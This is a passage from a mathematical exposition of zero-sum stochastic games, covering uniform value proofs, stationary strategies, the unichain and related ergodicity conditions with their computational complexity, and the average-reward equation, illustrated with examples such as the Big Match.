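v_(λ_t)(s_t) − E[v_(λ_t)(s_(t+1))] ≤ λ_t E[r_t − v_(λ_t)(s_(t+1))].

On average, then, play can move to a less valuable state only if the current payoff exceeds the value of the new state, and the drop is at most λ_t times that excess. The excess is at most d_(t+1) − d_t − 4ε. So the total drop is limited by the sum of λ_t(d_(t+1) − d_t), which is roughly the area under the graph of λ as a function of d. With λ = 1/d², the area to the right of d_1 is 1/d_1, which player 1 can make less than ε by starting with a high enough score.

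Changing λ_t to λ_(t+1) can also cause a loss, because it changes the value of the current state even though play hasn't moved. The 4ε in the update rule can cover this change if it is at most ελ_t, and we need the series to show that it is.

Suppose player 1 uses the rule λ = d^(−β), as in the original proof. Each stage changes the score by at most a constant, so λ changes by an amount of order λ^(1+1/β). Since v_λ changes at a rate of at most Cλ^(1/M − 1), its change is of order λ^(1/M + 1/β). For small λ, this is less than ελ if 1/M + 1/β > 1. We also need β > 1, because otherwise the area under the graph is infinite. Both conditions hold if

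1 < β < M/(M−1).

Such a β exists for every M. If M = 2, as in Renault's game, β can be anything between 1 and 2. If M = 10, β has to be below 10/9, so player 1 must adjust λ more slowly as the score rises. In the 1982 note, player 1 also keeps λ fixed for a block of stages at a time, with longer blocks when λ is small. The argument doesn't strictly need the series, since Sorin points out that a uniform value exists whenever the total movement of the discounted values is finite.

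After we subtract ελ_t for the change in v_λ and another ελ_t for approximating the sum by an area, a gain of at least 2ελ_t remains at every stage. Since values can't exceed 1, the expected sum of all the λ_t is at most 1/ε. λ_t equals λ_1 whenever the score is at its floor, so the expected number of such stages is at most 1/(ελ_1), a vanishing fraction of a long game. Player 1 therefore guarantees v(s) − 8ε in every sufficiently long game. Player 2 has a similar strategy.

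The bound on N can be very large. In the Big Match with ε = 0.01, Renault's conditions require a starting score of about 7,200, and the proof guarantees a payoff within 0.08 of the value only after about 500 billion stages. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with M = 11 gives the same guarantee after 144 stages.

### What the theorem does not provide

Mertens and Neyman's theorem gives a value v and ε-optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game. Renault's game shows that exactly optimal strategies need not exist, and the Big Match shows that the ε-optimal ones can't always be stationary or even Markov. *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) looks for Markov strategies under which payoffs accumulate evenly over a game of known length. The theorem's strategies have this property because they are nearly optimal in every long game, so the average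 payoff is close to v after the first tenth of the stages and after the first half. But they aren't Markov in general, so the paper has to construct different ones.

The players also have to see their payoffs, because player 1 can't update the score without them. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, note that past actions are irrelevant for optimal play under discounting, while the existence of the uniform value depends on observing the stage payoffs.

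The guarantee also holds for other ways of weighting the stages, as long as later stages never count more than earlier ones and the first weight is small. Ziliotto (2014) explains in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* that any average with nonincreasing weights is a mixture of ordinary averages over the first n stages, for different n. When the first weight is small, most of the mixture consists of long averages, so the same strategy is nearly optimal. Neyman (2026) adds that, for every ε, each player can choose an ε-optimal strategy that varies continuously with the weights, so correcting a small error in the estimated weights requires only a small change in strategy.

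If the weights can go up and down, the values may not even converge. Suppose the payoff alternates between 1 and 0, whatever the players do. The weighted payoff is then 1 if all the weight is on odd-numbered stages and 0 if it is all on even-numbered stages, no matter how thinly the weight is spread. Ziliotto shows that the values still converge to v if the weights vary slowly enough from stage to stage. How slowly they must vary depends on the lowest power of λ after the constant term in the series. But even some absorbing games have no single strategy that is nearly optimal for all slowly varying weights.

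### Starting states where stationary strategies are enough

From some starting states, players don't need memory. Vrieze calls a state easy for a player if the player can guarantee its value with a stationary strategy, and ε-easy if, for every ε > 0, the player can guarantee the value to within ε with a stationary strategy. He proves that all states with the highest average value are ε-easy for player 2, and at least one is easy for player 1. Likewise, all states with the lowest average value are ε-easy for player 1, and at least one is easy for player 2.

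The proof for player 2 is short. Let player 2 use an optimal stationary strategy for the λ-discounted game, and let player 1 use any stationary strategy. The discounted payoffs u satisfy u = λr + (1−λ)Pu. If we multiply by Q and use the fact that QP = Q, we get

Qr = Qu.

The average reward is thus a weighted average of the discounted payoffs from the states. None of these payoffs exceeds the discounted value of its state, so the average reward is at most the highest discounted value of any state. As λ falls to 0, this bound tends to the highest average value. So when λ is small, player 2 is within ε of optimal from a state that has this highest average value.

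If all states have the same average value, each state has both the highest and the lowest value, so both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies. They can use their discounted optimal strategies for a small λ. This result doesn't apply to the Big Match, because its open state has value 1/2 and its absorbing states have values 1 and 0.

A state with the highest value is not necessarily easy for player 1. Vrieze gives an example by Frank Thuijsman with four states. The reward is 1 forever in state 3 and 0 forever in state 4. The other two states are as follows.

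| State 1 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, then go to state 3 | 0, then go to state 4 |
| **B** | 0, then stay in state 1 | 0, then go to state 2 |

| State 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, then go to state 3 | 0, then go to state 1 |
| **B** | 0, then stay in state 2 | 2, then stay in state 2 |

States 1, 2 and 3 all have an average value of 1. But from states 1 and 2, player 2 can hold any stationary strategy of player 1 to 0:

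- If player 1 never plays T in state 1, player 2 plays L there forever. From state 2, player 2 either plays R until play returns to state 1 or, if player 1 never plays T in state 2 either, plays L forever.
- If player 1 sometimes plays T in state 1 but never in state 2, player 2 plays R in state 1 and L in state 2. Play then ends up in state 2 or state 4, where player 1 gets 0.
- If player 1 sometimes plays T in both states, player 2 always plays R. Play moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 until T meets R in state 1, and then it is in state 4 forever.

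Vrieze knows of no algorithm that finds the easy states of a game. He does give a set of equations that have a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies from every state. Their first condition is that v(s) = val[Σ p(s'|s,a,b)v(s')] in every state, so that neither player can improve the expected value of the next state. The second restricts player 1 to the actions that are optimal in this first matrix, and requires numbers w(s) such that

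v(s) + w(s) = val[r(s,a,b) + Σ p(s'|s,a,b)w(s')].

The third is the corresponding equation for player 2.

The second condition fails in Renault's game. The open state has value 1, so the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and T is player 1's only optimal action. In the second matrix, T against L has the entry 0 + w, where w belongs to the open state. By playing L, player 2 can therefore hold the value of this matrix to at most w, but the equation requires it to be 1 + w. Player 1 can preserve the state's value by playing T forever, but may never receive any payoff that way.

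### Fractional powers and stationary strategies

When both players have optimal stationary strategies, Vrieze's earlier bound limits the difference between the discounted and average values to at most a constant times λ. The series coefficients c₁ to c_(M−1) must then all be zero, so the lowest possible power after the constant term is λ itself.

| Game | Discounted value from the main starting state, for small λ | Optimal stationary strategies for both players? |
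|---|---|---|
| Renault's game | 1 − √λ + λ − … | No |
| Thuijsman's game, state 1 | 1 − √(2λ) + … | No |
| Big Match | 1/2 | No |

The √λ term is enough to rule out a pair of optimal stationary strategies in the first two games. The series for the Big Match has no such term, so we need the direct argument from the previous section.

In the rest game, the value of state 1 is 2 − √2 + (3/2 − √2)λ + …, with no fractional powers of λ. The limit, 2 − √2, is irrational, but this is unrelated to the exponents of λ.

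### Simpler proofs of convergence

Bewley and Kohlberg's proof relies on the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem. *The asymptotic value in finite stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2013) gives a more elementary proof that uses only finite Markov chains and systems of linear inequalities. Its main idea is that, for small λ, it is enough to consider stationary strategies that give each action a probability of about cλ^e, with a fixed coefficient c > 0 and exponent e ≥ 0.

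We start with player 1's optimal strategies along a sequence of λ's on which v_λ approaches its limit superior. Against a fixed pure stationary reply, player 1's payoff is a ratio of two polynomials in λ and the action probabilities. Its limit depends only on the relative sizes of the polynomials' terms as λ falls to 0. There are finitely many terms to compare, so we can pass to a subsequence on which all their ratios have limits, possibly infinite. Oliu-Barton then shows that some strategy of the form cλ^e gives the same limiting ratios, and therefore the same limiting payoffs, for all λ falling to 0 and not just along the subsequence. Player 2 has only finitely many pure stationary replies, so player 1 gets close to the limit superior against all of them once λ is small. The limit inferior therefore can't be lower, and v_λ converges.

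In Renault's game, the optimal probability q of B is about λ^(1/2), but any exponent strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same limiting guarantee of 1, because q and λ/q both tend to zero. In the Big Match, the optimal probability of T is about λ, and both the exponent and the coefficient have to be 1. If player 1 plays T with probability cλ, player 1's discounted payoff tends to c/(1+c) when player 2 always plays L and to 1/(1+c) when player 2 always plays R. The smaller of these limits is largest at c = 1.

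The guarantees of these strategies also have finite total variation as λ falls to 0. Oliu-Barton can therefore apply Mertens and Neyman's argument to them directly, which proves that the uniform value exists without using the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem. These results require finitely many states and actions, and the discounted values can fail to converge if the action sets are infinite.

### A formula for the limit value

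Shapley's equations determine the values of all states together, and they lose the payoffs at λ = 0. Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula that treats each starting state separately and still works in the limit. If the players use pure stationary strategies i and j, the discounted payoff from state s is a ratio of two determinants, N(i,j)/D(i,j), where D(i,j) is the determinant of I − (1−λ)P and is always positive. For any number z, form a large matrix with a row for each pure stationary strategy of player 1, a column for each of player 2's, and the entries

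N(i,j) − z·D(i,j).

An entry is positive exactly when the payoff is above z. The value of this matrix strictly decreases as z increases, and Attia and Oliu-Barton prove that it equals zero exactly when z = v_λ(s).

For Renault's game, dividing the matrix by λ² gives the rows (−λz, 1−z) and (1−z, −z). The resulting matrix has value zero when λz² = (1−z)², which again gives z = 1/(1+√λ).

Dividing the value of the large matrix by λ^n, where n is the number of states, and letting λ fall to 0 gives a result that is positive for every z below the limit value v(s) and negative for every z above it. In Renault's game, if z is between 0 and 1, the value of the 2×2 matrix tends to (1−z)²/(2−z), which is positive. If z is above 1, all four entries are negative. The sign changes at 1, the average value. Checking the sign at the midpoint of an interval that contains v(s) halves the interval, so repeating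 the test approximates v(s) in any game.

The matrix has as many rows as player 1 has pure stationary strategies, so it grows exponentially with the number of states. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is an open problem. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that approximating the average value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy to check. For the related problem of deciding whether the value is above one threshold or below a slightly lower one, either answer has a short proof that is easy to check.

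Comparing the value exactly with a threshold appears harder. It is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots of whole numbers, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. If the payoffs and transition probabilities are rational, v(s) is an algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026) proves the converse, that every real algebraic number is the value of some absorbing game in which all payoffs are zero until play is absorbed.

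## What the unichain condition says, and how it differs from similar conditions

The unichain condition requires every pair of stationary strategies, or every combination when there are more than two players, to produce exactly one recurrent class. This rules out every game so far in which a player has no optimal stationary strategy, because in each of them some pair produces two or more recurrent classes. When the condition holds, any given combination of stationary strategies has the same average reward from every starting state, because play always ends up in the same class. The condition allows transient states and depends only on the transition probabilities, not payoffs.

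### Small examples

The rest game is unichain. State 2 always leads back to state 1, and play moves from state 1 to state 2 only after T against L. If T and L both have positive probability, play keeps visiting both states, so the recurrent class is {1, 2}. Otherwise play stays in state 1 once it gets there, so the recurrent class is {1} and state 2 is transient. The unichain condition therefore allows the recurrent class to change with the strategies, as long as each pair of strategies produces only one.

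The Big Match is not unichain because its two absorbing states are separate recurrent classes. If player 1 always plays B, the open state is a third.

In the rest game, state 1 belongs to every recurrent class, but a unichain game need not have such a state. Feinberg and Yang give a one-player example with four states in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*. We can turn it into a game by letting player 1 choose in states 1 and 2 and player 2 in states 3 and 4. The player choosing rules out one of the other three states, and play moves to each of the remaining two with probability 1/2. Each state therefore leads to two others, so a recurrent class contains at least three states. Two such classes can't be disjoint when there are only four states, so the game is unichain. But the players can make any three states the recurrent class by always ruling out the fourth,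 so no state belongs to every recurrent class.

Now suppose that the player picks one of the other three states and play moves there with certainty. A single pair of strategies can then make play alternate forever between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4, depending on where it starts. That pair has two recurrent classes, even though the possible moves between states are the same as before. To tell whether a game is unichain, we therefore need to know which moves can result from the same pair of actions, as well as which moves are possible.

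### Checking pure strategies is enough

To verify the unichain condition, we only have to check the pure pairs of stationary strategies, not the infinitely many mixed ones. Suppose some mixed pair (x,y) produces two recurrent classes, C and D. In each state, pick one action for each player that has positive probability under x or y. If the players always choose these actions, every possible transition was already possible under (x,y), so play still can't leave C or D. A finite set that play can't leave contains at least one recurrent class, so the pure pair also has at least two.

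For this reason, *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration* (Akian, Gaubert, Naepels and colleagues, 2023) defines unichain games using only pairs of pure stationary strategies, one for each player. A game with three states and two actions per player in each state has 8 × 8 = 64 such pairs.

Checking a single pair of strategies that gives every action positive probability isn't enough, because mixing can merge recurrent classes. In what we call the stay-or-move game, there are two states, and player 1 alone decides in each whether to stay or move to the other. Each state is a recurrent class if player 1 always stays, but the two states form a single class if player 1 moves with positive probability in both.

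### Any two recurrent classes overlap

In a unichain game, the recurrent classes of any two pairs of stationary strategies share a state. To prove this, suppose (x,y) has the recurrent class C, (x',y') has the recurrent class D, and C and D are disjoint. Let the players use x and y in the states of C, and x' and y' everywhere else. The combined strategies are stationary because they depend only on the current state. Play cannot leave C or D once it enters, so the new pair has two recurrent classes, which contradicts the unichain condition. Federgruen and colleagues use this argument for games with countably many states.

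This lets us restate the condition without mentioning strategies. We say the players can *jointly hold* a nonempty set of states if, in each of its states, some pair of actions is certain to keep play in the set. A game is unichain exactly when the players can't jointly hold two disjoint sets. A player can hold a set *alone* if, in each of its states, that player has an action that is certain to keep play in the set whatever the other player does. Most related conditions in the literature also restrict which sets the players can hold, jointly or alone.

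### Irreducible games and games with separate parts

In an irreducible game, the recurrent class is always the whole state space, so the players can't jointly keep play within a smaller set of states. According to Rogers, Gillette assumed irreducibility in 1957 to prove that average-reward games have a value in stationary strategies. Hoffman and Karp still needed it for the convergent algorithm in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). Rogers relaxed the assumption to allow transient states. This makes a difference for the rest game, which is unichain but not irreducible.

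Federgruen and colleagues also allow several recurrent classes, as long as every pair has the same number of them. They collect the recurrent classes of all pure pairs and put two classes in the same group if they overlap or are linked by a series of overlapping classes. Their condition B.1 requires every pure pair to have exactly one recurrent class in each group. They prove that every mixed pair then has exactly one class in each group too. In a unichain game, all the classes overlap, so there is just one group.

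In effect, a game that satisfies B.1 consists of one or more unichain games, with no way to get from one to another, and possibly some states that are transient under every pair. For example, a game in which the players play a matrix game once, and the result determines which of two absorbing states they enter, always has two recurrent classes. It therefore satisfies B.1 but is not unichain. The Big Match violates both conditions, because it has two recurrent classes under some pairs and three under others.

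### Conditions on which states the players can reach

Federgruen and colleagues' second condition, B.2, requires each player to be able to reach every state from every other state with positive probability, whatever stationary strategies the others use. With two players, neither can then keep the game within a set smaller than the whole state space by acting alone. Federgruen and colleagues prove that B.1 and B.2 each guarantee a stationary equilibrium under average reward.

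Neither B.2 nor the unichain condition implies the other. The rest game is unichain but violates B.2, because player 2 alone can keep play in state 1 by always playing R. The matching game shows that B.2 can hold without the unichain condition. It has two states, in each of which both players choose heads or tails, and play moves to the other state only if their choices differ. It satisfies B.2 because each player can always make a move possible by choosing the opposite of an action the other sometimes chooses. But if both players always choose heads, each state is a recurrent class, so the game is not unichain.

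Other conditions come from Markov decision processes, where one player makes all the choices. A process is communicating if the player can get from any state to any other with positive probability. It is weakly communicating if this holds once we remove the states that are transient under every strategy. Every unichain process is weakly communicating. The stay-or-move game is communicating but not unichain.

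Tsitsiklis (2007) argues in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that weak communication, which he calls weak accessibility, is the natural condition for ensuring that the best average reward is the same from every starting state. If it fails, there are two states i and j, each recurrent under some strategy, such that play can never get from i to j. If the reward in j is then much higher than in all other states, the best average reward is higher from j than from i, and small changes to the rewards don't alter this. The best averages can still be equal by coincidence, for example if two unconnected parts of the process have the same best average. We can't rule that out without solving both parts.

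We can apply the same definitions to a game by treating the two players as one, but the value of a weakly communicating game may still depend on the starting state. Suppose player 1 receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. In state 1, player 1 decides whether to stay or move to the other state, and in state 2, player 2 decides. Together the players can get from either state to the other, so the game is communicating. But neither player wants to leave the state they control, so the average-reward value is 1 starting from state 1 and 0 starting from state 2.

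### Ergodic games

In *Ergodicity conditions for zero-sum games*, Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2014) look for a condition that accounts for the players' conflicting interests. They call a game ergodic if the average value is the same from every starting state, and remains so when we add any number g(s) to all the payoffs in each state s. They prove that a perfect-information game is ergodic exactly when there are no disjoint, nonempty sets of states I and J such that the minimizing player can keep the game in I, and the maximizing player can keep it in J, whatever the opponent does.

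One direction is easy to prove. If two such sets I and J exist, we can add a large number to the payoffs in J and subtract it from those in I. The maximizing player can then guarantee a high average payoff starting from J, and the minimizing player can guarantee a low one starting from I.

For the other direction, suppose the average value v(s) is not the same in every state. Letting λ fall to 0 in Shapley's equation gives

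v(s) = val[Σ p(s'|s,a,b) v(s')].

In a state where v is lowest, the minimizing player can therefore keep the expected value of the next state at this minimum. Since no state has a lower value, the next state is then certain to have the lowest value too. So the minimizing player can keep play within the set of lowest-value states, whatever the opponent does. By the same reasoning, the maximizing player can keep play within the set of highest-value states, and the two sets are disjoint. This argument also works if the players choose simultaneously.

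Every unichain game is ergodic, because the players can jointly hold any set that one of them can hold alone. The stay-or-move game is ergodic but not unichain, because player 1 alone can hold either state, while player 2 alone can hold only the set of both states. Ergodicity is the same as weak communication when there is one player, but with two players neither condition implies the other. The game with values 1 and 0 is communicating but not ergodic. For a game that is ergodic but not weakly communicating, suppose play stays in state 1 if the players' choices match and otherwise moves to an absorbing state. This game is ergodic because either player can make sure that play eventually leaves state 1 by tossing a fair coin at each stage. It isn't weakly communicating because the players can stay in state 1 forever by always matching their choices.

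A game can have the same average value from every starting state without being ergodic. Akian and colleagues give a four-state example in which that value is 1/3. But once play is in state 1 or 2, the minimizing player can keep it in those two states whatever the opponent does, and the maximizing player can likewise keep play in state 4. With other payoffs, state 4 can therefore have a higher value than states 1 and 2. States 1 and 2 always have equal values, and the value of state 3 is always halfway between those of states 1 and 4.

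The table compares each condition with the unichain condition. A "smaller set" is a nonempty set that leaves out at least one state.

| Condition | What the game must not have | Does every unichain game satisfy it? | Is every game that satisfies it unichain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | A smaller set that the players can jointly hold | No: rest game | Yes |
| Constant number of recurrent classes (B.1) | Two pairs with different numbers of recurrent classes | Yes | No: one matrix game, then one of two absorbing states |
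| Each player can reach every state (B.2) | A smaller set that one player can hold alone | No: rest game | No: matching game |
| Communicating | A smaller set that play can't leave, whatever the players do | No: a state that always leads to an absorbing state | No: stay-or-move game |
| Weakly communicating | A set that play can't leave, whatever the players do, and a disjoint set that the players can jointly hold | Yes | No: stay-or-move game |
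| Ergodic | Two disjoint sets, one for each player to hold alone | Yes | No: stay-or-move game |

An irreducible game satisfies all the other conditions. A two-player game that satisfies B.2 is both communicating and ergodic.

### The cost of checking

To check whether a game is unichain, we can treat it as a one-player process in which a single controller chooses both players' actions. Each pair of pure stationary strategies in the game corresponds to one pure stationary strategy of the controller, and we only need to check pure strategies. So the game is unichain exactly when this process is. Conversely, every one-player process is a game in which player 2 has only one action. Checking the unichain condition is therefore equally hard for games and one-player processes.

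Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether a process has a strategy with more than one recurrent class is NP-complete. Given such a strategy, we can check it quickly by counting its recurrent classes. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one exists.

His proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into this one. A 3SAT problem consists of a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. The process has a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable, and two hubs, a and b.

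- From a, play moves at random to a variable or a clause. At a variable, the controller chooses its true state or its false state. At a clause, the controller picks one of its three parts and goes to the matching state, for example the false state of y.
- From b, play moves at random to a second copy of one of the variables, where the controller again chooses its true state or its false state.
- From each true or false state, the controller chooses whether to go to a or b.

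Play returns to one of the hubs every three stages, so there can be two recurrent classes only if neither hub ever leads to the other. For each variable, the state that the controller chooses after a must lead back to a, and the one chosen after b must lead back to b. These must be different states, so exactly one of the variable's two states leads to a, and which one it is gives the variable's truth value. Each clause must also lead to a state that goes back to a, so at least one of its literals is true. A strategy with two recurrent classes therefore exists exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses.

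Feinberg and Yang found cases in which the check takes polynomial time. Their method identifies the states from which the controller can avoid a given state i forever. It first deletes i, then repeatedly deletes every action that could lead to a deleted state and every state with no actions left. When nothing more can be deleted, the remaining states are exactly those from which the controller can avoid i forever.

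If no states remain, i is in every recurrent class, so the process is unichain. If some remain, and either i is recurrent under every strategy or the controller can stay in i forever, the process is not unichain. If some remain and neither condition holds, the test is inconclusive. In the rest game, deleting state 1 also removes state 2, which proves that the game is unichain. In the four-state game, deleting any state leaves the other three, and the test is always inconclusive. Feinberg and Yang point out that many applications have a state that is recurrent under every strategy. In a queue or an inventory, it is typically the state in which the buffer is empty or full.

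The same procedure tests for irreducibility. A game is irreducible exactly when no states remain, whichever state we delete first. This is easier than checking the unichain condition because we need to look for only one set that the players can jointly hold, rather than two disjoint ones. According to Feinberg and Yang, Kallenberg found polynomial algorithms in 2002 for checking whether a process is irreducible, communicating or weakly communicating.

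If there are few states, we can also go through every set of states. For each set that the players can jointly hold, we delete its states and use the same procedure to check whether they can hold another set among the remaining states. A game with ten states and three actions per player in each has about 3.5 billion pure pairs but only 1,024 sets of states.

Ergodicity is also hard to check. Akian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a perfect-information game is *not* ergodic is NP-complete. Their algorithm takes on the order of 2ⁿn²m² time for n states and at most m actions per player in each state, so it is practical for games with few states and many actions.

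With one player, checking ergodicity takes polynomial time, while checking the unichain condition is hard. The reverse is true when two players move in turn and chance plays no role. Feinberg and Yang explain that a process without chance is unichain exactly when its graph of possible moves has no two disjoint cycles, and William McCuaig's work shows how to check this in polynomial time. Checking ergodicity in these games is hard, by a result of Yang and Zhao that Akian and colleagues build on.

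### How restrictive the condition is

The unichain condition excludes every game in which play can end in one of several permanent outcomes. In the fishing example, suppose the fleets can wipe out the fish for good. The state with no fish is absorbing, so it is a recurrent class by itself. The game is unichain only if the fish eventually die out whatever the fleets do, because if the fleets can together keep the stock alive, there is a second recurrent class. A unichain game can have at most one absorbing state, and if it has one, only the payoffs in that state affect the average reward.

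Many games without permanent outcomes also violate the condition. In the matching game, no move is irreversible, but the players can keep play in either state forever. A game that allows this isn't unichain, even if staying would be against one player's interests, because the condition doesn't depend on the payoffs.

In one-player problems, weak communication is often enough, but Tsitsiklis describes a case where the stronger unichain condition matters. The player wants to minimize one average cost while keeping another below a limit. If the process is unichain, there is an optimal stationary strategy, which may have to randomise. If it isn't, there are costs and limits for which some Markov strategy is optimal but no stationary strategy is.

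A game is unichain if play eventually returns to one fixed state from every state, whatever the players do. A small fixed probability of jumping to that state at every stage is enough. Adding such jumps to the Big Match would make it unichain, but T would no longer fix the payoff forever.

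## Optimal stationary strategies in unichain zero-sum games

In a finite unichain zero-sum game, both players have optimal stationary strategies for average reward, and the value is the same from every starting state. Shapley's theorem gives stationary strategies x_λ and y_λ that are optimal in the λ-discounted game. If these converge to x and y along some sequence of λ's falling to 0, then x and y are optimal for the average reward. Without the unichain condition, the limits may not be optimal. In the Big Match, for example, player 1's discounted optimal strategies converge to "always B", which is not optimal for the average reward.

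*Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* (Vrieze and Thuijsman, 1992) extends Gillette's result for irreducible games to all unichain games by taking limits of discounted games.

### Taking the limit of discounted games

We first need to know that small changes in the strategies have small effects on the average reward. For a stationary pair (x,y) with transition matrix P, the long-run shares of time in each state form a probability vector q with qP = q. In a unichain game, q is the only such vector.

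Let pairs (x_n,y_n) converge to (x,y), with matrices P_n and shares q_n. The set of probability vectors is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of the q_n converges to a probability vector q*. Taking limits in q_n P_n = q_n gives q*P = q*. Since q is the only solution, q* = q. Every convergent subsequence has this limit, so q_n converges to q. The average reward q·r(x,y) is therefore continuous in the strategies.

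We need the condition only to conclude that q* = q. In the one-player example where the player leaves state 1 with probability ε, the shares are (0, 1) for every ε > 0. Their limit solves the equation at ε = 0, but so does (1, 0), which is the correct answer if play starts in state 1.

The recurrent class can change in the limit without a jump in the long-run share of time spent in each state. In the rest game, if the players choose T and L with probabilities x and y, the game spends a share xy/(1+xy) of the time in state 2. State 2 is recurrent when x and y are positive and transient when x = 0, but this share falls continuously to 0 as x falls to 0.

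The same argument works for discounted payoffs. For a starting state s, let t be the vector of total discount weights of the stages spent in each state. It satisfies

t = λe_s + (1−λ)tP,

where e_s puts all its weight on s. If λ falls to 0 while the strategies converge, any limit of t satisfies t = tP. In a unichain game, the limit must again be q. The discounted payoffs therefore converge to the average reward of the limiting strategies, from every starting state.

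This convergence fails in the Big Match. If player 1 uses the optimal strategy for λ and player 2 always plays L, the open state and the absorbing state that pays 1 each have half the weight in the limit. But under the limiting strategy, "always B", play that starts in the open state never leaves it.

Write γ_λ(x,y) for the discounted payoff and γ(x,y) for the average reward. Since x_λ and y_λ are optimal, for all stationary strategies x' and y' we have

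γ_λ(x',y_λ) ≤ γ_λ(x_λ,y_λ) ≤ γ_λ(x_λ,y').

Letting λ fall to 0 along the chosen sequence gives

γ(x',y) ≤ γ(x,y) ≤ γ(x,y').

So neither player can gain by switching to another stationary strategy. By Blackwell's theorem for one player, no history-dependent strategy does better either, so x and y are optimal.

Shapley's theorem, the existence of a convergent sequence of strategies and Blackwell's theorem all hold without the unichain condition. We need the condition to take the limit in the three payoffs and to conclude that the value γ(x,y) is the same from every state. Federgruen and colleagues prove that the average reward is also continuous under their weaker condition B.1, which requires a constant number of recurrent classes, but the value can then depend on the starting state.

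Vrieze applies the theorem to players who care about both near and distant payoffs, with a payoff equal to δ times the discounted payoff plus 1−δ times the average reward. In a unichain game, the value is the same weighted sum of the discounted value and the average value. Player 1 can get arbitrarily close to this value by playing a discounted optimal strategy for a long time and then switching to an average-optimal one. The switch does not lower the average reward because the average value is the same in every state. In general, no strategy attains this value exactly.

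### The average-reward equation

A second proof avoids limits of strategies and gives a direct way to find optimal ones. It uses the equation

g + h(s) = val[r(s,a,b) + Σ p(s'|s,a,b)h(s')] for every state s,

where the unknowns are a single number g and one number h(s) for each state. The number g will turn out to be the average value. The bias h(s) measures the advantage of starting in s, in units of total payoff.

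Suppose we have a solution, and let player 1 use an optimal mix of the matrix game in each state. Whatever player 2 does, after every history

E[r_t + h(s_(t+1))] ≥ g + h(s_t).

Adding up these inequalities over n stages cancels all the h terms except the first and last, so

E[r_1 + … + r_n] ≥ ng + h(s_1) − E[h(s_(n+1))].

Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest h(s). In every n-stage game, player 1's optimal mixes guarantee an expected average of at least g − D/n, and player 2's optimal mixes hold it to at most g + D/n. So g is the value, and both stationary strategies are optimal. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n because it comes only from the h terms at the start and end of play.

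This argument doesn't use the unichain condition. We need the condition to prove that a solution exists. Let v_λ be the discounted values, choose a reference state s₀, and define

h_λ(s) = (v_λ(s) − v_λ(s₀))/λ.

If we subtract (1−λ)v_λ(s₀) from both sides of Shapley's equation and divide by λ, we get

v_λ(s₀) + h_λ(s) = val[r(s,a,b) + (1−λ)Σ p(s'|s,a,b)h_λ(s')].

This becomes the average-reward equation as λ falls to 0, provided that the h_λ(s) stay bounded.

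To see that they do, recall that the discounted payoff of a stationary pair is Qr + λHr. All rows of Q are identical in a unichain game, so the payoffs from two starting states differ only through the term λHr. We can write H as

H = (I − (1−λ)(P−Q))⁻¹ − Q.

The inverse exists for every λ from 0 to 1, and Q is continuous in the strategies. H is therefore continuous on a closed and bounded set, so a single constant bounds H for all stationary pairs and all λ. The values v_λ of any two states therefore differ by at most a constant times λ, and h_λ is bounded.

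The second game from Flesch and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Its open state and its absorbing state both have an average value of 1. If d is the bias of the absorbing state minus that of the open state, the equation for the open state reduces to

1 = val of the matrix with rows (0, 1+d) and (1, 0).

For d > −1 this matrix has value (1+d)/(2+d), which approaches 1 as d grows but never reaches it. For smaller d its value is 0. The equation therefore has no solution, and player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy. Federgruen (1977), in *On the functional equations in undiscounted and sensitive discounted stochastic games*, proves that if the average value is the same from every state, the equation has a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies.

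In a unichain game, the solution is unique up to adding a constant to every h(s). Federgruen and colleagues prove this by comparing two solutions h and h'. If player 1 plays optimally for h and player 2 for h', then h − h' in any state is at most its expected value at the next state. Applying this repeatedly shows that h − h' is at most its long-run average, and equal to that average on the recurrent class. If player 1 instead plays optimally for h' and player 2 for h, then h − h' is at least its long-run average under these strategies, and equal to it on their recurrent class. Any two recurrent classes in a unichain game overlap, so the two bounds are equal and h − h' is constant.

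### When the value depends on the starting state

Without the unichain condition, a single number g may not give the value from every state, and we need Vrieze's nested equations. These restrict the players to actions that are optimal in a first matrix game, whose entries are the expected values of the next state. If the value is the same from every state, all these entries are equal, so every action is optimal and the equations no longer restrict the players. The other two equations then both become the average-reward equation.

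The exact form of the restrictions matters. Federgruen (1977) restricts both players at once and gives a three-state example where this isn't enough. The payoff is always 0 in states 1 and 2, and always 2 in state 3. From state 1, play moves as follows.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | to state 2 or 3, with probability 1/2 each | stay in state 1 | to state 3 |
| **B** | to state 2 with probability 3/4, to state 3 with probability 1/4 | to state 3 | to state 2 |

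The value of state 1 is 1, so the first matrix has rows (1, 1, 2) and (1/2, 2, 0). In this matrix, player 1's only optimal action is T, and player 2 plays optimally if they never choose R and choose M with probability at most 1/3. If we restrict both players to these choices, the next equation has a solution. But always playing T is not optimal in the stochastic game, because player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always playing M. If player 1 plays B with positive probability, player 2 can hold the average reward below 1 by playing L, so player 1 has no optimal stationary strategy.

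In Vrieze's second equation, player 2 can play M with certainty. The entry for T against M is then w(1), but the value of the matrix has to be 1 + w(1). The equation has no solution, which correctly shows that optimal stationary strategies don't exist for both players.

### The rest game under average reward

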